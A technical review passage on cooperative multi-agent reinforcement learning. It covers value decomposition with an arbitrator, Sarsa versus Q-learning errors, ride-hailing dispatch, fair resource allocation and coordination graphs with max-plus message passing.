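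The description of the experiment is also inconsistent. According to the text, all methods received the same hand-made bonuses and used the same learning rate, but the table of settings lists no hand-made bonuses for DMARL-RSA and shows a higher learning rate and more updates per batch for MAPPO. Akella reports an effect size of 2.84 between MAPPO and DMARL-RSA, but the reported means and standard deviations imply about 42. For DMARL-RSA and independent PPO, Akella reports 0.12, but the same calculation gives about 1.5.

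The paper's "Fundamental Limitation Theorem", a short sketch, states that the equilibrium of individually shaped rewards does not necessarily match the global optimum. This is true, but establishing a fundamental limit would require a proof that the two can never match, or rarely do. The sketch also assumes that each bonus depends only on an agent's own state and action, which excludes difference rewards, including those an agent at the bar could compute from the attendance on its own night.

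The experiment suggests that this particular network didn't help these three agents. This is unsurprising, because the bonus doesn't have the potential-based form that would leave the equilibria unchanged, and the network receives no information about the team that the agent didn't already have.

Central training does not outperform independent learning under every reward. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares the best independent method with the best centrally trained one across tasks that mix cooperation and competition. The independent method led by 8.1% when each agent received only its own payoff. It trailed by 1.7% when an agent's reward also included its partners' payoffs, and by 3.5% under a fully cooperative reward.

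## Can agents learn values separately and leave the choice of action to one component?

Difference rewards and payments change what an agent learns, so that its own choice serves the total. Another design leaves each agent's reward alone and takes the choice of action away from it. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed this for a single system with several aims, such as a vehicle that should arrive quickly and also avoid collisions. Each aim has its own *subagent*, which learns Q-values from its own reward. At every step, the subagents report their Q-values for every possible action, and an arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum:

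$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s,a')$$

Each subagent learns its own values without needing to know the other subagents' rewards, and a central component chooses the action. The same scheme applies to a team if each member is a subagent and the action a is the joint action.

Russell and Zimdars argue that reporting values works better than recommending actions. Suppose two subagents value three actions like this:

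| | Left | Right | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Subagent 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 16 |

If each subagent reported only its preferred action, the arbitrator would have to choose between left and right, for a total of 10. It needs the subagents' values for each action to find the compromise worth 16.

Those numbers are useful only if they predict what will happen after the action, and this depends on the learning rule. Russell and Zimdars found that the system reaches a globally optimal policy if the subagents learn with Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning.

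### Why Sarsa gives the right sum

Under Sarsa, each subagent j updates its Q-value with its own reward r_j and the action a′ that the arbitrator actually takes next:

$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a') - Q_j(s,a)\,\big]$$

Every subagent has the same s, a, s′ and a′, because there is only one system and it takes only one action. Write Q for the sum of the subagents' Q-values and r for the sum of their rewards. Adding up all the updates gives

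$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

This is the Sarsa update of a single learner that receives the total reward. The arbitrator picks the action that maximises Q, as that learner would. The subagents therefore together behave exactly like one central Sarsa learner, even though none of them receives the total reward.

The derivation requires the subagents' rewards to add up to the global reward. The subagents must share one learning rate α and one discount factor γ, or the terms can't be collected into a single bracket. Each must see the full state, since the arbitrator's next action depends on all of it. As usual for Sarsa, finding an optimal policy also requires the arbitrator to keep trying every action in every state while its exploration declines to zero, and the learning rate to fall at a suitable speed.

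Sprague and Ballard published the same idea in the same year, in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (2003). Simpkins and Isbell, in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019), treat the two methods as equivalent. Earlier methods found the best policy for each goal and then merged the policies, but Sprague and Ballard object that separately optimised policies may perform badly once merged.

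### Why local Q-learning gives the wrong one

A subagent that uses Q-learning updates towards r_j + γ max Q_j(s′, a′), where the maximum is over its own Q-values. It evaluates the next state as if it will choose the next action, but the arbitrator will choose it. Adding up these updates gives a sum of maxima where a central Q-learner would have the maximum of a sum, and

$$\sum_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')$$

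The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every subagent. Otherwise the left side is too high, because it adds up outcomes that can't all happen. In the table above, the sum of maxima is 20, but no action is worth more than 16.

The arbitrator maximises the total of the agents' forecasts, but those forecasts contradict each other. This fault differs from the selfishness of agents that each control their own action, because the arbitrator does act for the total.

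*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how adding up separately learned values can fail. A system can wait, go to goal 1 or go to goal 2. Each goal is worth 1 to its own subagent and nothing to the other, and reaching either one ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, each subagent values waiting at 0.9, because it expects to go to its own goal on the next step. The sum is 1.8 for waiting and 1 for either goal, so the arbitrator waits. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it keeps waiting forever and earns a total reward of 0.

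The system waits even when one goal is better than the other. If goal 1 is worth 3 and goal 2 is worth 1, waiting scores 3.6 and going to the better goal scores 3. So the problem differs from that of the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay, and breaking ties at random wouldn't help. More data would only make each subagent's estimate of 0.9 more certain. Adding subagents makes the problem worse. With n equal goals, waiting scores nγ, so the system is stuck whenever γ is above 1/n, which for ten goals means any discount factor above 0.1.

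With Sarsa, the system gets out of the trap without intervention. If the subagents start with the same mistaken values and a learning rate of 1, both multiply their value for waiting by 0.9 each time the system waits and then waits again. After six such updates, the sum of these values has fallen from 1.8 to 0.96, and the arbitrator chooses to go to a goal.

Laroche and colleagues call a state an *attractor* if

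$$\max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j \max_{a} Q_j(s,a)$$

and prove that attractors are exactly the states in which a system with these values would prefer to stay put if it could. It may not be able to. A system without a waiting action can leave an attractor, but it can also wander around a group of them without ever completing a goal.

They also prove two conditions that rule attractors out. The first is that no action ever sets any subagent back by more than one lost turn. This can hold in scheduling, where working on one job merely delays the others. It fails in navigation, where walking towards one target usually means walking away from another. The second condition suits navigation better. There are no attractors if every move can be undone, rewards are never negative and

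$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{|A|-1}$$

where |A| is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, γ can be at most 1/3. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away is then worth about 0.00005, so the system is almost blind to anything distant. Even a system without attractors may be far from optimal. The theorems only promise that it won't prefer to stand still.

### Which next action should a subagent assume?

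Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions a subagent (they say "advisor") can make about what happens next.

- *Egocentric*: the subagent's own best action comes next. This is local Q-learning.
- *Agnostic*: a random action comes next.
- *Empathic*: the arbitrator's best action comes next.

In the example with two goals worth 1 each, the three assumptions give these sums:

| Assumption | Waiting | Either goal | Arbitrator's choice |
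|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.8 | 1 | Wait |
| Agnostic | 0.86 | 1 | Go to a goal |
| Empathic | 0.9 | 1 | Go to a goal |

Agnostic values add up correctly, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But their sum is the value of behaving at random, so an arbitrator that picks the best action by these values is only guaranteed to do better than random behavior. It is also too cautious. Suppose taking a fruit gives a reward of 1, but one of the four possible next moves carries a penalty of 10. A competent arbitrator would take the fruit and then avoid that move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agnostic value of taking the fruit is 1 − 0.9 × 10/4 = −1.25, so the system doesn't take it.

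The empathic rule is

$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a^*) - Q_j(s,a)\,\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a')$$

Adding this up over the subagents gives Q-learning on the total reward, because a* is the action that maximizes the sum of the Q_j(s′, a). Laroche and colleagues prove that this leads to the globally optimal policy if every subagent sees the full state. The subagents can therefore safely use the best next action, as long as it is best for the sum and the same for all of them, so taking a maximum isn't what makes local Q-learning fail. As in ordinary Q-learning, exploration doesn't lower the values.

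*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this idea to goals with a strict order of priority, where a less important subtask may choose only among actions that are good enough for the more important ones. It proves that, at least with finitely many actions, a subtask can learn its values under the arbitrator's policy from experience collected by a different policy.

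### Trying the three assumptions in a maze

Laroche and colleagues tested the assumptions on Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions. Each of the 75 positions other than the start has a 50% chance of containing a fruit, which gives a reward of 1. Touching either of the two randomly moving ghosts gives a reward of -10. Each possible fruit has a subagent that observes only the player's position, and each ghost has one that observes the positions of the player and that ghost. The full game has about 10^28 states, while all the subagents together distinguish 17,252 local states.

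With γ = 0.9, the egocentric system walked to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghost perfectly but scored barely better than the weakest baseline, a linear Q-learner. With γ = 0.4, it came close to the best possible score. Laroche and colleagues calculate that the player, which can stand still by walking into a wall, can get stuck in this maze only if γ is above 0.5. The agnostic system with γ = 0.9 did fairly well but rarely ate all the fruit because it kept away from the ghosts. The empathic system with γ = 0.9 was nearly optimal after 10 of the 50 training periods, though it had some trouble with the last fruits. A standard deep Q-network that learned the whole game at once remained far from the optimum.

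On these results, lowering γ looks as good as the empathic method, and games ended about 20 turns sooner. But it is more sensitive to noise. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every subagent's reward, the egocentric system could no longer detect distant fruit, because the fruit's discounted value was smaller than the noise. The empathic system did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

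Another of their experiments suggests why a wrong sum can be worth learning. They trained neural networks to reproduce exact values on a 5×5 grid with five fruits, using only 1,000 example states. If both are known perfectly, the true values lead to better moves than the egocentric ones. But finding the true values means solving a route-planning problem, while the egocentric value of a state depends only on the distance to each fruit. With so few examples, networks trained on the egocentric values chose better moves, and they learned even faster with a separate output for each fruit. This advantage tended to collapse as γ approached 1, where attractors appear.

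### What is lost when subagents see only part of the state

The Pac-Boy subagents see very little of the state, so the proof for the empathic method doesn't cover them. This gap matters because small local states are much of the reason to split up a problem. Simpkins and Isbell give the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a 5×5 grid. A single learner needs 25^3 = 15,625 states, while a food subagent and a wolf subagent need 625 each.

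The food subagent doesn't observe the wolf, but the arbitrator's next move depends on where the wolf is. Suppose the food is two steps away. If the wolf is elsewhere, the rabbit goes straight there, and with γ = 0.9 the food is worth 0.9. If the wolf is in between, the rabbit takes a six-step route around it, and the food is worth 0.59. The food subagent can't distinguish these situations, so if they are equally common, it learns a value of about 0.75, which is too low when the path is clear and too high when the wolf blocks it. That average also shifts whenever the arbitrator's policy changes, so the subagent faces the same non-stationarity as an independent learner with teammates.

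Empathic subagents with partial views have to guess the arbitrator's next action from what they can see. Their values then no longer add up to the global ones, and Laroche and colleagues have no proof that learning converges, though it always did in their experiments. Egocentric and agnostic subagents are still guaranteed to converge if each local state is enough to predict the next one, because their assumptions don't depend on what the arbitrator does. With partial views, a designer must therefore choose between guaranteed convergence to values known to be wrong for the total and a method that aims at the right values without that guarantee. I expect the empathic method to be the better choice in most tasks, and the Pac-Boy results suggest the same, but they come from a single game.

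### Adding up rewards on different scales

Adding the subagents' values also assumes that all subagents measure reward in the same units. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf subagent's rewards by 10, as might happen if a different programmer had written that subagent. The combined system then settled on a lower score, because avoiding the wolf outweighed finding food almost everywhere.

No arbitration rule avoids every problem of this kind. Simpkins and Isbell cite a result based on Arrow's voting theorem. With three or more actions, no rule can simultaneously work for every set of subagents, respect unanimous preferences, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore the scale of each subagent's values, and prevent any one subagent from always deciding the action. Summing the subagents' values fails the scale condition.

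Their alternative, Arbi-Q, has an arbitrator that learns which subagent's action to take in each state, using a separate reward for the system as a whole. It scored about as well as summing did when the reward scales matched, and rescaling the wolf subagent's rewards did not hurt its performance. It worked equally well whether the subagents used Sarsa or Q-learning. However, the arbitrator must itself learn, which requires the global reward and possibly the full state. It also takes only one subagent's preferred action at a time, so it would miss the compromise worth 16.

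Scale is less of a problem when a team's global objective is a sum of rewards, because those rewards must already be in comparable units, such as money or passengers served.

### Many agents and limited resources

In a large team, Q-decomposition, like joint-action learning, has too many joint actions to evaluate. Many practical systems therefore let each agent evaluate only its own actions and have the arbitrator ensure that the chosen actions are compatible.

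Suppose two drivers value two passenger orders like this:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 10 | 8 |
| Driver B | 9 | 3 |

Both drivers prefer order 1, but only one can have it. If it goes to driver A, who values it more, driver B gets order 2 and the total value is 13. An arbitrator that compares whole assignments gives order 2 to A and order 1 to B, for a total of 17.

The arbitrator is needed because orders are scarce. If there were enough orders of each kind for everyone, each value would depend only on one driver's own action, so the drivers could choose separately and still maximise the sum. Value decomposition networks use this fact to let agents act alone after central training.

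Scarcity also brings back the sum-of-maxima error. If these two drivers learn with local Q-learning, they value this situation at 10 and 9 because each expects to get order 1. Those values total 19, but the best possible total is 17. As before, the remedy is to evaluate the next state using the assignment the arbitrator would make there.

Proper and Tadepalli (2009), in *Solving Multiagent Assignment Markov Decision Processes*, split the decision into two levels. A central upper level searches for a good assignment of agents to tasks, and at the lower level the agents use reinforcement learning to carry out their assigned tasks. Because the search handles competition for tasks, the agents can learn values that don't account for it.

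### Matching drivers to passengers

The largest use of this design is in ride-hailing. *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Tang and colleagues) describes the system used by DiDi, a company that matches tens of millions of trip requests a day. The paper views the drivers as a cooperative team, but there are far too many joint actions to learn about directly, so it treats each driver as an independent agent, following *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018). A driver's state is a place and a time of day, an action is to serve an order or stay idle, and the reward is the price of the trip. The global objective is the sum of these rewards over all drivers.

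The system collects open orders and free drivers for a few seconds, then solves an assignment problem for the whole batch. Before DiDi used learning, the system minimised total pickup distance. Maximising total price would have been a poor substitute because, when orders outnumber drivers, it would serve the most expensive trips, however far away they were, and repeatedly ignore people who wanted a short ride.

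Learning adds the long-run effect of a trip. Let V(s) be the income that a driver in state s can expect over the rest of the day. The weight of a match that pays r and takes the driver from s to s′ is

$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose a driver is in a zone worth 25. One order pays 10 and ends in a suburb worth 12, and another pays 8 and ends in a zone worth 24. Without discounting, the orders' weights are 10 + 12 − 25 = −3 and 8 + 24 − 25 = 7. The first order pays more, but taking it is worse for the driver than waiting.

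Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a later version that keeps updating a simple table of V(s) while the service runs. Riders and drivers sometimes cancel, so the update weighs both outcomes by the estimated probability p of completion:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,p\,(r + \gamma V(s')) + (1-p)\,\gamma V(s) - V(s)\,\big]$$

This update uses the trip that the matching step assigned, not the one that would have been best for the driver. The table therefore estimates income under the arbitrator's actual choices, as Sarsa does, which avoids the sum-of-maxima error.

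Practice departs from the theory in other ways. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues rescale the price, the change in V and a penalty for things like pickup distance to between 0 and 1, then combine them with weights tuned in simulation, so the arbitrator no longer maximises an estimate of total income. The values also don't account for how drivers affect one another. If a zone looks valuable because ten drivers usually find good trips there, the matching step may send twenty, and half of them won't find good trips, but the table will be corrected only afterwards.

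Field tests still show gains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that an earlier version with a neural network improved driver income, response rates and completed orders by about 0.5% to 2%. The later version ran for two weeks in five cities, alternating with the existing dispatcher every three hours, and raised driver income by 1.342%. The larger cities gained most, and the smallest had no gain or a slight loss. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues estimate that major performance measures improved by up to 5.3% after a full launch in one international market, but this figure is less certain because a full launch leaves no randomised comparison. All of these tests compare ways of scoring matches for a central matching step, so they provide little evidence about how drivers would do if they chose for themselves.

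The learning is also less distributed than in Q-decomposition. Each value describes one driver's future, but the company learns a single table from every driver's trips, and the drivers themselves don't compute or report anything.

*GenMatch* (2026) describes the conventional industrial pipeline in similar terms. The pipeline predicts the outcome of each possible driver-order pair separately, combines the predictions with a hand-designed formula and passes the scores to a matching solver. GenMatch would replace these stages with one model that produces the whole assignment, so the evaluation of pairs would be centralised as well as the choice between them.

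### Shared rides

Matching gets harder when several passengers share a vehicle, because a vehicle's action is then a group of requests to add to its current route. Shah, Lowalekar and Varakantham (2019), in *Neural Approximate Dynamic Programming for On-Demand Ride-Pooling*, handle this in four steps, once a minute:

1. List the groups of requests that each vehicle could serve without excessive delay.
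2. Use a neural network to score the future value of each vehicle after each of its options.
3. Solve an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, that gives each vehicle one option and each request to at most one vehicle. It maximises the number of requests served now plus the sum of the future values.
4. Use the chosen assignment to update the network.

Shah and colleagues split the total value into a sum over vehicles, citing Russell and Zimdars. This split is exact, but each vehicle's value still depends on where all the others end up. They therefore assume that a vehicle's long-run prospects barely depend on what the others do in the current minute. For 1,000 vehicles with 20 options each, this reduces the number of network evaluations from 20^1000 to 20,000. To account for competition, they also give the network the number of vehicles nearby, which they found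 made learning much more stable.

The method computes the learning target by solving the integer program again for a stored situation, so a vehicle's value reflects the requests it would be assigned, not the ones that would be best for it alone. Exploration also has to respect the constraints. Random actions might assign one passenger to two vehicles, so the method adds random noise to the values and uses the integer program to find a valid assignment.

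They tested the method on taxi requests in Manhattan, with 1,000 to 3,000 vehicles and about 320,000 requests per weekday across the city. The fairest comparison is with a baseline that generates options the same way but ignores the future. Compared with that baseline, learned values raised the share of requests served by up to 16 percentage points, a relative improvement of 40%. This was partly because the system turned down some requests shortly before the rush hour, which left vehicles better placed for the peak.

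The gain was largest when passengers tolerated little delay, and it shrank as the fleet grew, because almost any assignment works when there are plenty of vehicles. Under the strictest delay limit, two older methods without learned values did at least as well because they searched more thoroughly for ways to combine requests, so performance depends on the quality of the options as well as the quality of the values.

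### Dividing resources fairly

An arbitrator that maximises a sum may give everything to the same few agents. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, address this for a general class of problems that they call "distributed evaluation, centralized allocation". Each agent i estimates Q(o_i, a) from its own observation o_i, and the arbitrator solves

$$\max_{x} \sum_i \sum_{a} x_i(a)\, Q(o_i,a)$$

where x_i(a) is 1 if agent i gets action a and 0 otherwise. Every agent gets exactly one action, and the total use of each resource can't exceed the supply. Kumar and Yeoh point out that this describes how the system acts and not how it learns. They train their agents centrally, with one network and pooled experience.

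To include fairness, they replace the objective with (1 − β)U + βF, where U is the agents' total earnings and F is the negative of the variance in those earnings. Suppose two agents have earned 4 and 8, and a new resource is worth 2 to the poorer agent and 4 to the richer one. The variance, now 4, falls to 1 if the poorer agent gets the resource and rises to 16 if the richer one does. Giving the resource to the poorer agent changes the objective by 2(1 − β) + 3β, and giving it to the richer agent changes it by 4(1 − β) − 12β, so the poorer agent gets the resource once β is above about 0.12.

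Each agent receives its own part of the change in variance as a fairness reward. To compute it, the agent needs only its own earnings and the team's average. Kumar and Yeoh then compare three ways to learn:

- *Joint optimisation* learns one value for the weighted mixture.
- *Split optimisation* learns separate values for earnings and fairness, and mixes them when the arbitrator chooses.
- *Fair-only optimisation* learns fairness values and adds them to an existing model of earnings.

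Split optimisation is empathic in Laroche and colleagues' sense. Both values learn from the assignment that the arbitrator would make using the mixture, so neither is trained as if it alone controlled the next step. In practice, an operator can change β without retraining. In one task, three trained models covered nearly the whole range of trade-offs. The fair-only version sometimes did worse at high β, which Kumar and Yeoh attribute to situations that were rare in the fixed earnings model's training. That model had also been trained to predict earnings under an arbitrator that maximises earnings alone, which is a mild form of the egocentric error.

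They prove that raising β never makes the next allocation less fair, and that a large enough β selects the fairest one. Both results assume perfect estimates and agents that look only one step ahead. Perfect estimates are hard to get because an agent's fairness reward depends on what the others receive. In the example above, when the poorer agent gets the resource, the richer one also receives a fairness reward of 1.5 for doing nothing, and it can't predict that reward from its own action.

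The table compares split optimisation with two earlier methods for fair multi-agent learning, FEN and SOTO, on four small tasks with four to ten agents. Each cell gives total earnings, then the variance between agents.

| Task | Split optimisation | FEN | SOTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job, agents take it or leave it | 95.8 / 2.5 | 99.9 / 1,840 | 90.9 / 422 |
| One job on a grid | 88.6 / 13.4 | 94.9 / 1,683 | 80.6 / 242 |
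| Collecting parts to build units | 99.4 / 6.8 | 13.3 / 41.6 | 43.8 / 49.9 |
| Resources that make their owner faster | 108.1 / 1.3 | 47.4 / 45.9 | 43.0 / 3.3 |

In the two job tasks, split optimisation earned 4 to 7% less in total than FEN but divided the earnings far more evenly. FEN's poorest agent earned nothing. The comparison somewhat favors Kumar and Yeoh's methods, because FEN and SOTO were designed for agents that choose their own actions, and Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them to work with resource limits. They also picked β for their own methods using a score that puts most of its weight on variance.

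### What the arbitrator depends on

An arbitrator has to collect values from every agent and solve its problem before the next decision is due. Shah and colleagues needed less than a minute per batch, which was just fast enough. DiDi has only a few seconds, which is one reason it uses simple values and a standard assignment problem with fast solution methods. When links are slow or unreliable, or when the value of one agent's action depends heavily on what its neighbors do, agents may do better to choose the joint action by exchanging messages.

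The arbitrator also depends on agents reporting their values truthfully. In the example with two drivers, suppose driver A reports 20 for order 1 instead of 10. The arbitrator then gives order 1 to A, because 20 + 3 is more than 8 + 9. Driver A gains 2, and the true total falls from 17 to 13. This could happen if the agents had different owners, but not at DiDi, where the company computes all the values itself, or among subagents that one designer has programmed to report what they learn.

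## How can agents choose a joint action by exchanging messages?

An arbitrator has to hear from every agent before anyone can act. A team doesn't need one if each agent's action directly affects only a few others, as on a computer network, where each machine mostly affects the machines it is connected to. Each agent can then exchange messages only with those neighbours, and the team can still find the joint action with the highest total value.

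### Coordination graphs

Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, represent such a team as a *coordination graph*. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents that have to coordinate directly. The value of a joint action is a sum of local terms, each involving a few neighbouring agents. With terms for single agents and for pairs, it is

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i f_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$$

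where E is the set of edges and every term may also depend on the state s.

Suppose three agents form a chain, and each can play 0 or 1. The pairs earn:

| | Both play 0 | Both play 1 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

*Variable elimination* finds the best joint action by removing one agent at a time. Agent 1 works out the most it can contribute for each of agent 2's actions, which is 4 if agent 2 plays 0 and 3 if it plays 1. It sends these numbers to agent 2 and drops out. Agent 3 does the same, sending 1 and 5. Agent 2 compares 4 + 1 = 5 for action 0 with 3 + 5 = 8 for action 1, so it plays 1 and tells its neighbours, who then also play 1. Agents 1 and 2 would earn more as a pair if they both played 0, but the team would earn 5 instead of 8.

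If an agent has two equally good actions, it picks one and announces it in its return message, so the team can't end up with one agent playing a and the other c, as it can in the penalty game.

A chain of 30 such agents has more than a billion joint actions, but elimination needs only about 120 small calculations. The amount of computation depends on the order in which agents drop out. If agent 2 dropped out first, it would have to report a value for each of the four combinations of its neighbours' actions, and agents 1 and 3 would then have to coordinate with each other. In general, the amount of computation is exponential in the graph's *induced width*, the largest number of neighbours that any agent has when it drops out. Finding the best order is NP-complete, but removing the agent with the fewest neighbours first usually works well. On a dense graph, elimination may be hardly better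 than checking every joint action.

Guestrin and colleagues computed the local terms from a known model of the environment, so their agents didn't learn by trial and error. In their test, each agent decided when to reboot one machine on a network. Rebooting repairs the machine but loses the job it is running, while a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. Thirty machines have over 10^28 states and a billion joint actions, but the running time grew only linearly with the number of machines for a given type of network and set of local terms.

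### Max-plus

For denser graphs, Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, replace elimination with a cheaper method called *max-plus*. Each agent i repeatedly sends each neighbour j one number for every action that j could take:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big\{ f_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_{k \in \Gamma(i)\setminus j} \mu_{ki}(a_i) \Big\}$$

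Here Γ(i) is the set of i's neighbours, and the sum covers all of them except j. The message estimates how much reward the agents on i's side of the edge can get if j plays a_j. Each agent then picks the action that maximises f_i(a_i) plus the sum of its incoming messages.

In the chain, agents 1 and 3 send agent 2 the same numbers as before. Agent 2 combines agent 3's numbers with the payoffs of its own pair and sends agent 1 the values 5 and 8. These are the best totals the team can reach if agent 1 plays 0 and 1 respectively, so agent 1 plays 1 without hearing from agent 3. Max-plus can handle dense graphs because each message covers one agent's actions, not combinations of several agents' actions.

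On a *tree*, a graph without cycles, the messages stop changing after finitely many rounds and the result is exact. If several joint actions are equally good, the agents must announce their choices in an agreed order. On a graph with cycles, an agent's message can travel round the loop and return to it as if it were new information, and the message values then grow without limit. Subtracting the average from every message keeps the values small but doesn't guarantee that they stop changing or that the resulting joint action is good. Kok and Vlassis therefore have the team remember the best joint action found so far. To compare joint actions without a central controller, the agents add up their payoffs along a tree they all know in advance.

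They tested both methods on random graphs of 15 agents. With about five neighbours per agent, choosing one joint action took:

| Actions per agent | Variable elimination | Max-plus, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.8 seconds | 0.010 seconds |
| 10 | 339.8 seconds | 0.032 seconds |

The second row understates the difference because the average leaves out graphs on which elimination ran out of memory. With ten actions, this happened on 466 of the 700 graphs with more than four neighbours per agent. Elimination was faster on graphs with fewer than about 2.5 neighbours per agent. Max-plus with memory found near-optimal joint actions at every density, though it needed more rounds on dense graphs.

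One computer ran all the agents in these tests, so the times don't include communication time. If each round took 10 milliseconds over a radio link, 100 rounds would take a second. Kok and Vlassis found that far fewer rounds are often enough.

### Learning the local values

In *sparse cooperative Q-learning*, also from Kok and Vlassis, agents learn the local terms from their individual rewards. The designer supplies the graph. In the agent-based version, each agent stores a value for every combination of its own action and its neighbours' actions, written **a**_i, and updates it by

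$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}_i) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s',\mathbf{a}_i^*) - Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}_i)\,\big]$$

The asterisk marks the joint action that maximises the total in the next state. The agents find this action by variable elimination. The rule is the same as the empathic rule of Laroche and colleagues, except that the agents exchange messages instead of using an arbitrator.

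An agent's table grows exponentially with the number of its neighbours. The edge-based version avoids this by storing a value for each pair of connected agents. One way to update it is to divide each agent's reward equally among its edges:

$$Q_{ij} \leftarrow Q_{ij} + \alpha\Big[\frac{r_i}{|\Gamma(i)|} + \frac{r_j}{|\Gamma(j)|} + \gamma\,Q_{ij}(s',a_i^*,a_j^*) - Q_{ij}\Big]$$

If the next state is the chain game, the edge between agents 1 and 2 contributes 3 to this update, not the 4 that the pair could earn on its own. The alternative is to work out each agent's error across all its edges and then divide that error among them:

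$$Q_{ij} \leftarrow Q_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{k\in\{i,j\}} \frac{r_k + \gamma\,Q_k(s',\mathbf{a}^*) - Q_k(s,\mathbf{a})}{|\Gamma(k)|}$$

where Q_k is half the sum of the values on agent k's edges. Kok and Vlassis call these the edge-based and agent-based updates.

They first compared the methods on one-state games with 12 agents, four actions each and about 17 million joint actions. Every edge had one pair of matching actions that gave a reward between 5 and 15. If only one of the edge's two agents chose its action from that pair, the edge gave no reward. The table shows the reward after 15,000 rounds as a share of the best possible reward.

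| Method | 1–2 neighbours per agent | 4–5 neighbours per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Random search that remembers the best result | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| Agent-based values, variable elimination | 100% | too slow to test |
| Edge-based values, agent-based update, max-plus | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Edge-based values, edge-based update, max-plus | 98.6% | 92.6% |

Random search does better than independent learning, so it is the stronger baseline. On the densest graphs, edge-based values with the edge-based update do only slightly better than random search. The agent-based version wasn't practical there because it would have needed to store 33,792 values on average, compared with 440 for the edge-based version.

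An earlier method by Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, coordinated reinforcement learning, reached only 41 to 44%, about what random play earns. It corrects every local term by the full error in the global value. With 12 terms and the learning rate of 0.2 used here, each update shifts the total by 2.4 times the error, so the estimate overshoots and the next error for the same joint action is 1.4 times as large. Kok and Vlassis also report that the Q-values blew up. A learning rate below about 0.17 would prevent this growth in the error, so the poor result may be due more to the learning rate than to the method.

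In the other test, which has several states, eight sensors watch two moving targets. Each sensor can focus left, focus right or rest, and focusing gives it a reward of -1. At least three sensors must focus on a target at once to hit it. The third hit captures the target and gives three sensors a reward of 10 each. The results are averages over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes in ten runs, including exploratory actions.

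| Method | Reward per episode | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, programmed by hand | 38.5 | 3.8 |
| Edge-based values, edge-based update, max-plus | 27.7 | 8.8 |
| Agent-based values, variable elimination | 24.8 | 6.4 |
| One central table of joint actions | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Independent learners | 6.0 | 31.1 |

The central learner can represent the best policy, but it has 6,561 joint actions to try in each state. It soon settled on a way to capture the targets in which some sensors focused unnecessarily. The edge-based learner can't represent a capture exactly, since a capture takes three agents and each of the learner's terms covers only two. It still received more reward than the central learner because it had far fewer values to learn. None of the learners reached the best policy, and Kok and Vlassis have no proof that their method converges.

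### Neural networks on a graph

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) replaces the tables with neural networks. Every pair of agents uses the same payoff network, which takes in a summary of what the two have seen and done. Experience from one pair therefore improves the estimates for all the others.

In the climbing game, if the team's value has to be a term for agent 1 plus a term for agent 2, the best fit to random play ranks (c, c) highest. A single edge between the agents can represent all nine payoffs, so they can learn that (a, a) has a payoff of 11 and choose it together. In larger teams, passing messages still takes much less computation than checking every joint action. With eight agents, six actions each and an edge between every pair, one round of messages takes on the order of 2,350 operations, while there are 1.68 million joint actions.

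A pair of agents can have many payoffs to learn. Two StarCraft units with 13 actions each have a table of 169, and they seldom try most of these combinations. The deep coordination graphs of Böhmer and colleagues can approximate the table by a sum of products, each of which needs only 26 network outputs. In the group's predator-prey tasks, which penalise a predator for attacking alone, this was the only method tested that solved the harder versions. In StarCraft it beat QMIX, a leading method with centralised training, on some maps but not all. Its training is centralised too, because one set of networks learns from every agent's experience.

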